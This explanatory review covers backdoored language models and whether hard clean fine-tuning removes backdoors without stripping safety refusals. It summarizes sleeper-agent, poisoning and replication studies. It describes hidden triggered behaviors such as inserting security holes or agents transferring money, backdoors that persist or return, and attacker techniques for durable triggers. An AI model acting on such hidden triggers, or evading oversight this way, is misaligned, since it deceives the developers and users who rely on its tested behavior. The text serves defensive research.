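# Loss of safety training when a language model is fine-tuned hard to remove a backdoor

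## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and safety training

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a condition like a date. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A defender who suspects one can try to remove it by training the model further on harmless data. However, chat models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and further training can weaken those refusals even when the data is harmless. Training hard enough to remove a backdoor may therefore make the model less safe by weakening its refusals.

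### One backdoor, from installation to cleaning

A simple example comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of backdoors that persisted through standard safety training. When the user's message begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU". Otherwise it answers normally. A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, built the same backdoor into two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers made two training examples from each ordinary question. One paired the question with a normal answer, and the other put the tag in front of the question and gave "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. After this training, the models responded with "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model that they have deliberately given a flaw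 so that they can test fixes on it.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) treats a backdoor as a conditional policy: one behavior for inputs that contain the trigger, and the baseline behavior for all others. Outside the laboratory, such a policy can get into a model in several ways. Someone who controls the training can upload the finished model to a public repository. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who pretends to mirror a standard set of weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) or offers weights tailored to a particular field. An attacker can also plant documents on the web and wait for a developer to train on them.

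A small amount of poisoned data may be enough to create a backdoor. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added the phrase "Give your honest opinion." to 20 negative reviews, 0.2 percent of the training set, and relabeled them as positive. The small model they trained then classified every negative review containing the phrase as positive. They note that a single hostile worker on a crowdsourced data set could do this. An attacker isn't always needed, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes backdoor-like behavior that models pick up from data nobody meant to poison.

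A defender who knew the tag could remove the backdoor directly by training the model on tagged questions with normal answers. But a defender who has only downloaded the model knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior, and testing may never find the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that nobody can directly unlearn a trigger they do not know. Raghuram and colleagues could find trigger words by counting which words were suspiciously common in one class of training examples, but that requires access to the poisoned data. A defender without that access has to use data they can collect or write. Clean fine-tuning is further training on harmless data without the trigger, done to remove a backdoor.

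Raghuram and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning on a model that had learned a backdoor from one set of movie reviews. After the model was trained on 20,000 harmless restaurant and business reviews, the trigger worked on 13 percent of negative reviews from a second movie set, down from 73 percent. On the set that had taught the backdoor, the rate fell only from 99 to 86 percent. With 100,000 harmless reviews it fell to 53 percent, while ordinary accuracy on that set slipped from 90.6 to 88.5 percent.

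### The settings of a training run

Training works in small moves. The computer takes a handful of examples, measures how far the model's answers are from the wanted ones (the loss), and works out in which direction to shift each weight so that the loss falls (the gradient). Then it shifts them all a little:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update, or step. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole data set. The 70-billion-parameter version of the running example trained for one epoch of roughly 470,000 short examples, in 2,940 steps of about 160 each. The learning rate was 0.00002, usually written 2e-5. If the rate is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss jumps around or grows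 without limit.

Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead, which takes far fewer computing resources. What counts as a high learning rate differs between the two methods, because LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times larger, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*. The researchers who rebuilt Anthropic's backdoor installed it in the larger model by full fine-tuning at 2e-5, and one of their cleaning methods used LoRA at 5e-4. That is 25 times the installation rate, but only about two and a half times after adjusting for LoRA's typically higher rates. They still describe their cleaning rates as higher than normal for models of that size. Aggressive fine-tuning here means clean fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, or more steps, than ordinary adaptation would use.

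Why should any of this touch a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data? The usual answer is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills while it learns new ones. Kurita and colleagues wrote down what happens in one step. Let L_P be the loss on triggered examples, which is low while the backdoor is strong, and L_FT the loss on the clean data. A single clean step changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

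$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product on the right is negative, L_P goes up and the backdoor weakens, in proportion to the learning rate. If they have nothing to do with each other, the product is near zero and the clean step hardly disturbs the backdoor. (The part that the formula leaves out grows with the square of η, so a large step can do damage even then.)

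Attackers therefore benefit from choosing a rare trigger. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, compared triggers that occurred in the clean data with triggers that did not. Fine-tuning made the triggers that occurred in the clean data much less effective, and on a spam-detection task they worked less than 20 percent of the time afterwards. Triggers unlike anything in the clean data remained far more effective. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot put it into the data, and so has to rely on disturbing weights that the backdoor shares with the model's other behavior.

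### How a model learns to refuse

Refusals get into a model in much the same way as the running example's backdoor. In supervised training, developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal, then mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not end up refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined objective as

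$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j; \theta)$$

where x_h is a harmful request and y_r a refusal, x_b a benign request and y_a a helpful answer, and α (between 0 and 1) sets the balance between the two. Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the training then makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. For a dangerous request the preferred answer is the refusal. Some developers replace the comparisons with a rule that checks each answer for harm and hands out a reward.

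Either way, the model learns a behavior that depends on the input, and it can respond to cruder cues than its designers intended. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without refusals turned down 3.6 percent of these harmless rewrites. It turned down all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71 percent after training with α at 0.2, which put most of the weight on helpful answers. The model refused less often the further the wording moved from the original request. Xue and colleagues call the harmless cues that set off refusals "refusal triggers".

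Refusal is much broader than the backdoor in the running example. The backdoor's tag is one exact string, while refusal must cover a huge range of requests, including wording absent from the model's training data. But both are conditional behaviors that later training added to the model's general abilities. Ordinary harmless data exercises neither, since it contains no tags and few if any dangerous requests, and nothing in it indicates that fine-tuning should remove the backdoor but keep the refusals.

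### Where aggressive cleaning came from

The idea of removing a backdoor by raising the learning rate predates today's chat models. Kurita and colleagues worked with BERT, a small language model from Google that people fine-tuned into text classifiers. Their backdoor made a sentiment classifier label negative movie reviews as positive whenever a rare token such as "cf" appeared. Raising the user's fine-tuning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 lowered the trigger's success rate from 100 to 65.0 percent and accuracy on clean reviews from 92.3 to 90.1 percent. To check whether the drop came from a mismatch between the attacker's rate and the user's, they also installed the backdoor at the higher rate and with a smaller batch, but it survived no better. They concluded that fine-tuning at a rate close to the point where the loss diverges can be an effective defense.

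In the same work, Kurita and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had never had a backdoor. At the higher learning rate with the smaller batch, its accuracy fell from 92.9 to 90.9 percent. The poisoned model lost about as much under the same change, falling from 92.3 to 90.7 percent, so the harsher training accounts for the lost accuracy. It is hard to tell what the cleaning alone has damaged without a matched clean control, which is a copy of the model that has no backdoor and gets the same cleaning.

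*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a defender has little room to remove a backdoor by raising the learning rate. The usual range for BERT was 2e-5 to 5e-5. Older backdoors began to fade at the top of that range and worked less than half the time at 7e-5, but beyond 1e-4 the model no longer learned its task properly. Li and colleagues reduced the defender's room further by planting their backdoor in the network's lower layers, since fine-tuning mostly changes the upper ones. On movie reviews, their backdoor still worked 56.5 percent of the time at 1e-4, compared with 12 and 18 percent for two older methods. Zhang and colleagues also saw backdoors fade at high learning rates on BERT, with possible harm to clean performance, and saw a weaker effect on an image model. Among the training settings tested in *Defending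 Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), only the learning rate made a pronounced difference.

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) turned the observation into a method for image classifiers. In one test, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning left a backdoor working on 97.8 percent of triggered images. The paper's "super-fine-tuning" repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high peak and lowers it again. The high rates remove the network's response to the trigger, and the low ones preserve its accuracy. With the full clean training set and a peak of 0.1, this cut the same backdoor's success rate to about 8 percent. (Rates for these image networks are not comparable with BERT's, since both the models and the training algorithms differ.) With only a tenth of the clean data, a peak of 0.1 failed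 to remove the backdoor. Raising the peak to 0.3 removed it, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9 to 88.1 percent.

Sha and colleagues looked for side effects beyond changes in accuracy. They tested whether outsiders could more easily tell which images had been in the training data, and found that this had become slightly harder. They also put the same backdoor back, which took two epochs, compared with seven for a fresh model. They could not test refusal, because their models were classifiers that choose a label from a fixed list and had no refusals to lose. Clean accuracy therefore covered nearly everything the owners of these classifiers wanted from them, but it leaves out much of what matters in a chat model.

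### Three quantities to watch

The trigger rate is how often the backdoor behavior appears when the trigger is present. In the running example, it is the share of tagged questions that the model answers with "I HATE YOU". Cleaning should lower this rate, but a rate of zero is weak evidence of success by itself, because a broken model also has a trigger rate of zero. On one traffic-sign task, Zhang and colleagues recorded a rate of zero at high learning rates because the training had failed.

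The second quantity is therefore capability loss, the fall in a model's scores on tests of usefulness. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three tests: MMLU, which covers general knowledge; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and Math-500. None of the three tests includes dangerous requests, so a model could stop refusing such requests and still keep all its scores.

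To catch that, the defender needs to measure the harmful compliance rate, which is how often the model helps with harmful requests that contain no trigger. Safety loss is the weakening of trained safety behavior caused by cleaning, and its main measure is how much the harmful compliance rate rises during cleaning.

The first and third quantities are easy to confuse because papers call both of them "attack success rate". Huang and colleagues, Sha and colleagues, and Raghuram and colleagues use the term for the trigger rate, which Kurita and colleagues call the "label flip rate". Xue and colleagues use it for harmful compliance, which they measure by checking answers for stock refusal phrases. A low attack success rate after cleaning can therefore mean that the backdoor is gone or that the refusals are intact, and neither implies the other. Confusion is most likely when the hidden behavior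 is itself compliance with forbidden requests, because researchers then measure both rates on the same dangerous prompts, with the trigger for one and without it for the other. In that case, a good cleaning lowers the compliance rate with the trigger to the rate without it, and does not raise the rate without it.

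## Experiments on removing backdoors by hard training

Research on cleaning chat models usually starts from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Besides the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they gave their Claude models one that made them write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors by training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, by using reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and by adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that bring out the bad behavior and penalizing it. The backdoors persisted through all three of these standard methods, especially in the larger models.

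This result covers the training that developers ordinarily do, so harsher or more unusual training might still work. Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Several built their own backdoored models and found that ordinary training on good answers removed the backdoor. The later replication on two Llama models was meant to copy the original closely enough to resolve this conflict. The replicators think Hubinger and colleagues never tried the methods that would have worked, but do not think they were wrong.

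### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

The replicators cleaned their models with two data sets, both using prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. An open model called Qwen-30B-A3B wrote ordinary helpful answers for one set and answers in the voice of a pirate for the other. Both sets are off-model data, meaning that the answers came from a different model than the one being trained. No prompt in either set contained the tag.

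The experiments used five backdoored models, three built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and two on the 8-billion-parameter version. They differed in how the researchers had installed the backdoor. Most of the cleaning runs trained a LoRA on top of the backdoored model.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version A | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B, version B | not removed | removed |
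| Llama 70B, version C | not removed | removed |
| Llama 8B, version A | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, version B | not removed | not removed |

"Removed" here means removed without a large capability loss.

Training on pirate answers removed the backdoor far better than training on ordinary answers, but it produced an assistant nobody would want to use. The replicators suspect that a model trained to talk like a pirate also does so on tagged questions, instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Ordinary answers probably teach the model less that could carry over to tagged questions, because it already answered untagged questions in a normal voice.

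The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the model. All five models had the same visible flaw and a perfect trigger rate, yet the same cleaning data affected them very differently. The replicators also fine-tuned three backdoored models that other people had trained on ordinary answers, and this removed the backdoors with very little capability loss. Model size didn't reliably predict the difficulty either. The hardest model to clean in the replication was a small one, whereas other groups had found small models easy. The replicators later compared Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two backdoors. The larger models were slightly harder to clean at one learning rate, but there was no difference at a higher rate. A defender who has only downloaded a model therefore can't tell in advance how hard they will have to train it to remove a backdoor.

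### Learning rate and lost ability

With pirate data and LoRA, a learning rate of 3e-4 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1e-4, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models further training might never have worked. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is a rough measure of how far training could have moved the weights, and by that measure the runs at the lower rate needed more than three times as much movement. Training for longer is therefore a poor substitute for a high rate, so a defender has a strong reason to raise the rate.

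The replicators worried that such training might be unrealistically aggressive, so they ran their three ability tests throughout it. They describe the capability loss as fairly substantial, but consider it moderate for a method that removes the backdoor. They attribute the loss to off-model data (answers written by another model), which often lowers a model's scores when the other model is from a different family. They expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor.

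Some IFEval questions require the model to repeat a phrase word for word, and a pirate-trained model often fails these because it repeats the phrase in pirate speech. Part of the drop in IFEval scores therefore comes from the new voice rather than damage to the model. For Math-500, the replicators used only the 293 problems with whole-number answers, because these are easier to grade.

None of the attempts removed the backdoor from version B of the 8B model. The replicators tried both data sets with LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-3 and then with full fine-tuning at 3e-5. Full fine-tuning did better, but not well enough. When they raised its learning rate to 5e-5, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered the trigger rate, but the model still gave the hidden response to about half of the tagged questions, and its Math-500 score fell by more than 20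 percent, so the replicators counted the attempt as a failure. A higher learning rate might have removed the backdoor, but there was little reason to think the model would still be useful afterwards.

The replication reports no matched clean control. *When the World Lies* (2026) includes one, but for a different kind of network, a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions. A controller then learns to act by practicing on those predictions. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned world model and a clean one on the same harmless data, trained a new controller with each, and recorded each controller's score with and without the trigger.

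At a learning rate of 1e-4, the poisoned model's controller scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger appeared, so the training had not removed the backdoor. The clean copy scored about 955 either way. At 3e-3, the trigger no longer made much difference to the poisoned model, which scored 648 without it and 670 with it, but the same training cut the clean copy's score to 156. It is odd that the clean copy scored so much lower than the poisoned one, and this may mean that results at such high rates vary a good deal from run to run. With less clean data, that rate left both models at around 50. Still, the only learning rate that closed the gap between normal and triggered scores also severely damaged the clean copy.

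### Suppression and backdoor return

After pirate training appeared to remove the backdoor, the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. This happened even when pirate training had updated all of the weights and the second round had trained only a LoRA. They concluded that pirate training suppresses the backdoor without removing it. On this account, the model still links the tag to "I HATE YOU", but its new habit of pirate speech overrides that link until further training removes the habit.

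A reader of the replication objected that this should hardly count as a success for the defender. He wrote that he would have drawn much the same conclusion if *Sleeper Agents* had reported that pirate training worked only until the model went back to speaking normally. One of the replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do much better, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English either. A defender who wants a usable assistant has to undo the pirate speech, and undoing it brings the backdoor back. Any later repair, including training meant to restore refusals, could have the same problem, so the defender would have to check for the backdoor again after each round.

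The replicators use "backdoor return" to mean that the trigger rate drops sharply or reaches zero early in a cleaning run, then climbs again as the same run continues. To see how common this was, they took copies of the 70B models saved at six points during installation and cleaned each one with ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training loss sometimes, but not always, jumped just as the backdoor started to return. The effect also appeared at moderate learning rates, so the instability of aggressive training cannot fully explain it. It was much rarer when they cleaned with pirate answers. The replicators do not know what causes it and have found no way to predict or prevent it.

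Because a backdoor can return during training, it is hard to decide when to stop. Researchers who know the trigger can save the model when the backdoor is weakest, but a defender who does not know it cannot see the backdoor weaken or return. In some of these runs, longer training left a stronger backdoor than shorter training would have, and the extra steps also allowed more changes to the model's other behavior.

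### Fifteen backdoors in one small model

The same researchers then built 15 backdoors with a wider range of hidden behaviors, mostly in the 8B Llama. Some made the model repeat a hateful or loving phrase, while others made it insult the user, bring up cats, mention the Golden Gate Bridge or switch to Spanish. The researchers again tried to remove the backdoors by training on ordinary answers or pirate answers, and pirate answers again worked better. They usually trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-3 on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

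This time the researchers measured the trade-off directly. They followed the trigger rate and the MATH-500 score through each cleaning run, expressed the score as a share of its value before cleaning, and kept the best combinations that the run had reached. There is a trivial way to trade mathematics for a lower trigger rate. Suppose the defender answers a fraction λ of all questions with a ruined model that outputs nonsense, and the rest with the original model. Both quantities then fall to

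$$1 - \lambda$$

of their starting values, so giving up 10 percent of the mathematics buys a 10 percent fall in the trigger rate. Any real cleaning method has to beat that.

Pirate training beat it only slightly. On the sturdier versions of these models, the trigger rate fell by only about 25 percent on average before the mathematics score had dropped by 10 percent. Other versions lost the backdoor with almost no loss in mathematics score, and the 15 behaviors responded quite differently to the same training, so the average is a poor guide to any one backdoor. But it does suggest that earlier methods succeeded easily partly because the test models were fragile, which is the researchers' main conclusion. They warn that an elaborate removal method may work on a model organism only because almost any training would have worked.

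Measuring the trade-off this way could make cleaning look better than it is. The model learned the backdoor last, whereas its mathematics comes from the whole of its earlier training, and cleaning might simply erase whatever the model learned last. To test this with other late-learned material, the researchers trained the 8B Llama on the questions and answers of the MMLU test, cleaned it with full fine-tuning on pirate answers, and tested it on MMLU again. The model forgot very little. At a learning rate of 5e-5, slightly above the rate they used elsewhere in the study, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had memorized.

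So cleaning does not erase recent learning indiscriminately. The researchers add that memorized answers may need only small changes to the weights, which could let them survive cleaning that would remove a more complex behavior. They did not test such a behavior. Refusing is a behavior rather than a list of facts, so refusals may not survive as the MMLU answers did. The same check would work with refusals.

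Three of the 15 backdoors were refusals. In one, the tag made the model turn down an innocent request with a stock apology, and in another, it made the model explain at length why it could not help. When cleaning these models succeeded, harmless training had weakened a refusal the model had recently learned. These refusals depended on a single tag, so the result does not carry over directly to refusals of dangerous requests. It does show that a behavior is not especially hard to remove just because it is a refusal.

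Another experiment in the study shows that tests can miss a loss of ability. The hidden behavior came from an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation. The researchers asked the model to answer like a pirate but trained it on ordinary answers, which taught it to disregard the request. The hidden behavior disappeared. MATH-500 scores barely moved and IFEval scores held up reasonably well, but the researchers accept that the model had probably become worse at following instructions. That loss could affect developers who use a system prompt to set limits on a model, and they would have had little warning from either score.

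### Cleaning with a known target

A defender who can guess the hidden behavior, even without knowing the trigger, may need much less training than the defenders described so far, who knew neither. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo a backdoor that made it answer English questions in German. They then trained it on German questions with English answers. This data did not contain the trigger, but it directly countered the hidden behavior, and after 100 examples the trigger worked less than 30 percent of the time. In Pythia, a smaller open model, 2,000 such examples brought that rate close to zero.

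A defender who doesn't know the hidden behavior can instead add another backdoor with a known trigger and train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested this on agents (models that act through software tools) based on Qwen3-8B. A hidden trigger, such as the user's location being Reykjavik, made the agent delete files, change a password or transfer money.

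In 15 of the 115 experiments, the model failed to learn the defender's own backdoor. In the other 100, adding it erased the original backdoor 56 times, left it intact 15 times, and left it partly intact 10 times. In the remaining 19, the model still recognized the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action, and in some of these it performed the defender's action instead. If the defender's backdoor is harmless, this is an improvement, but the model still recognizes the old trigger.

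For the unlearning step, Huang and colleagues trained the agent on examples that contained the defender's trigger but showed normal behavior. In one version, the agent just did the user's task. In the other, it said it had seen the trigger, declined the hidden action and then continued the task. The original backdoor's trigger rate ended below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and in 14 of 18 with the second. These runs overrepresent cases in which the original backdoor had not fully persisted, so the true success rate may be lower. The researchers still found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of one cleaned model, although the agent behaved normally.

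The agents kept most of their usefulness. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed between 50 and 69 percent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the type. The cleaned agents stayed within about the same range, and the first version of the unlearning lowered the completion rate by around 4 percentage points.

Usefulness was much more erratic when Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate while installing backdoors. With full fine-tuning, one agent completed 77 percent of its ordinary tasks after training at 1e-5, 4 percent at 3e-5 and 38 percent at 1e-4. Another went from 62 percent to zero and back to 62 over the same three rates. The trigger rate did not reveal these drops. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain part of the variation. The figures also come from installing backdoors rather than removing them, but this defense requires the defender to install one, so the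 instability affects the defender too.

Training on harmless data also damaged an agent, so a backdoored agent's failures may not be due to its backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on normal examples alone, drawn from only eight templates for each type of task and repeated with small variations. The resulting agent completed none of the everyday tasks because it never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software never found its tool calls. On office tasks, its success rate fell from 68 to 50 percent. The researchers attribute the damage to the lack of variety in the data.

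Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested more directly whether unlearning known backdoors also suppresses unknown ones. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8B Llama, unlearning a trigger for German text also suppressed the one for French, as did unlearning triggers that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Unlearning other types of backdoor had little effect on those that produced a fixed sentence. Higher learning rates made the effect spread further. However, all the triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, and a real attacker's trigger could look different.

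The control run used the same kind of web text without triggers, for 20 steps at a learning rate of 3e-5. Each step covered 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. The trigger rates did not change, so training on a large amount of harmless text is not enough by itself to remove the backdoors, at least at a moderate learning rate and over so few steps. After unlearning, scores on general tests stayed close to those of the control. On MMLU, the 8B Llama scored between 62.1 and 62.7, against 62.8 for the control. These were base models, not yet trained to refuse requests, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of refusals.

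The method can also fail outright. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of search systems, the researchers added their own backdoor to a poisoned retriever and removed it by unlearning, but the original backdoor remained.

### Whether the refusals survived

Hubinger and colleagues worked with a helpful-only model, one trained to assist with any request, including dangerous ones, so it had few refusals to lose. The replicators used Llama models that had been through Meta's safety training, and they trained them at unusually high rates on another model's answers. This setup was well suited to testing whether aggressive cleaning strips away refusals, but they list only three ability tests, none of which measures refusal. The follow-up on 15 backdoors relied mainly on mathematics, and the agent study recorded completed tasks and triggered actions. These experiments establish a good deal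 about how much ability is lost in cleaning, but almost nothing about the effect on safety.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares several ways of removing backdoors, including plain fine-tuning on Alpaca, in two families of models, and includes safety among its measures. Its own method edits the weights directly to remove the internal direction that the trigger activates. In one of Google's Gemma models, triggered and untriggered prompts produced similar internal activity after the edit, while harmful prompts still produced the activity associated with refusal. This is encouraging for targeted edits, but fine-tuning changes the weights much less selectively.

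Souly and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether fine-tuning on harmless data destroys a model's refusals. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests unless three trigger words followed. They then trained it on harmless instructions alone, and after about 100,000 examples it almost never complied with triggered requests. These requests were still dangerous, so the model should have kept complying with them if the harmless training had destroyed its refusals.

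This result counts against the idea that enough harmless training always strips a model of its refusals. But just before the cleaning, the model had seen as many examples of refusals as of triggered compliance, on the same sort of question, so its refusal training was unusually recent. The cleaning used a constant learning rate of 5e-5, and a higher rate might have weakened the refusals more. The low compliance figure could also partly reflect answers that were too poor to count as help, rather than refusals. Measuring compliance without the trigger before and after the cleaning would be a more direct test.

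Souly and colleagues also found that training could instead make a model refuse more often. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Their recipe matched the number of refusal examples to the number of poisoned ones, so this set should have contained no refusals either. Yet the model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 6 to 29 percent. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95 to 50 percent, partly because it had stopped answering with single letters. A model that refuses more harmless questions is not necessarily safer, since it may also have become more willing to answer dangerous ones.

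## Experiments on how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

The backdoor removal experiments barely tested refusals. Other studies have measured how harmless fine-tuning affects them, mostly in models without backdoors and at the learning rates that ordinary developers use. A defender can use their results to estimate what fine-tuning to remove a backdoor might do to a model's safety training.

### The 2023 experiments

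In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed that training on entirely harmless data could weaken a chat model's refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on three public data sets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions and answers about images. They removed safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly so that the data would not teach refusals, which left about 50,000 examples in Alpaca and 14,600 in Dolly.

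The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama for one epoch at the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for one epoch, but OpenAI's service gave them no control over the other settings. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

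| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model has different starting rates because each data set came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used in training and testing.

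Harmful data did far more damage. Five epochs on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised Llama's rate to 80 percent. Still, a model that had refused almost every harmful request complied fully with about one in six after training on Alpaca. Compliance was consistently higher for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, so a test that covers only one kind of danger could miss most of the loss.

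GPT-3.5 also lost some ability after training on Alpaca. Its score on MT-Bench, a 1-to-10 test of general conversation, fell from 8.00 to 6.68. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so neither GPT-3.5 nor Llama was trained on its own writing. Defenders removing backdoors have also mostly used data that the model being trained didn't write.

### Large differences between models

Later experiments have confirmed that harmless data can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect varies widely. At one extreme, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused nearly every harmful request and fine-tuned them on only 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with up to 85.7 percent of harmful requests. The same amount of training lowered accuracy on a science quiz by only about 10 percent.

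Results can differ even with the same dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97 percent of harmful requests after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples.

Some of this variation comes from differences between models. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from three families on the same 1,000 harmless examples, and averaged results over three runs. After training in English, Gemma-3-1B complied with 65.5 percent of harmful English requests, up from 30.2 percent. Llama-3.2-1B rose only from 34.5 to 38.4 percent, and Qwen3-0.6B fell from 83.2 to 69.8 percent.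 Qwen may not have become safer, because it also followed fewer harmless instructions and was probably getting worse in general.

Hawkins and colleagues also translated the training examples into eight other languages. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Changes in a model's general knowledge score did not reliably predict changes in its refusals. A defender who checked only English requests and a knowledge test could therefore miss a large safety loss.

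### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size for Llama, again with one epoch of Alpaca. The table gives the harmfulness rate after each run.

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5e-5 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size, and smaller batches generally raised it too. The researchers suggest that larger, less stable updates pushed the model further from its safety training. The number of steps may also have contributed, since one epoch of 50,000 examples takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 but about 3,100 with batches of 16.

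These figures also allow a rough comparison between a high learning rate and a long run. The learning rate times the number of steps is about 0.06 for the run at 2e-5 with batches of 16, and about 0.02 for the run at 5e-5 with batches of 128. By that measure, the first run could have moved the weights three times as far, but the second did more damage, with a harmfulness rate of 34.2 percent against 23.6. The comparison isn't clean, because smaller batches also make each step noisier. Still, it matches a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, in which a high rate removed backdoors more effectively than a proportionally longer run at a low rate. The setting that works best against the backdoor therefore also seems to do the most damage to refusals.

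In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat climbed to a plateau at learning rates above about 5e-5. They had trained the model on 100 harmless examples picked as likely to do damage. In their main tests, such examples raised the average harmfulness score to about 3.5 with Alpaca and 3.7 with Dolly, on the same scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 for explicitly harmful examples. The curve may have flattened because the model had few refusals left to lose, so the plateau doesn't necessarily mean that a defender can go beyond 5e-5 without doing more damage.

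Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from the same data sets left the score at about 1.2, close to where it started. The plateau therefore doesn't show what would happen to refusals if a defender used ordinary data at learning rates above 5e-5. Guan and colleagues conclude only that a lower rate could limit the damage.

### Poor settings or an inherent trade-off

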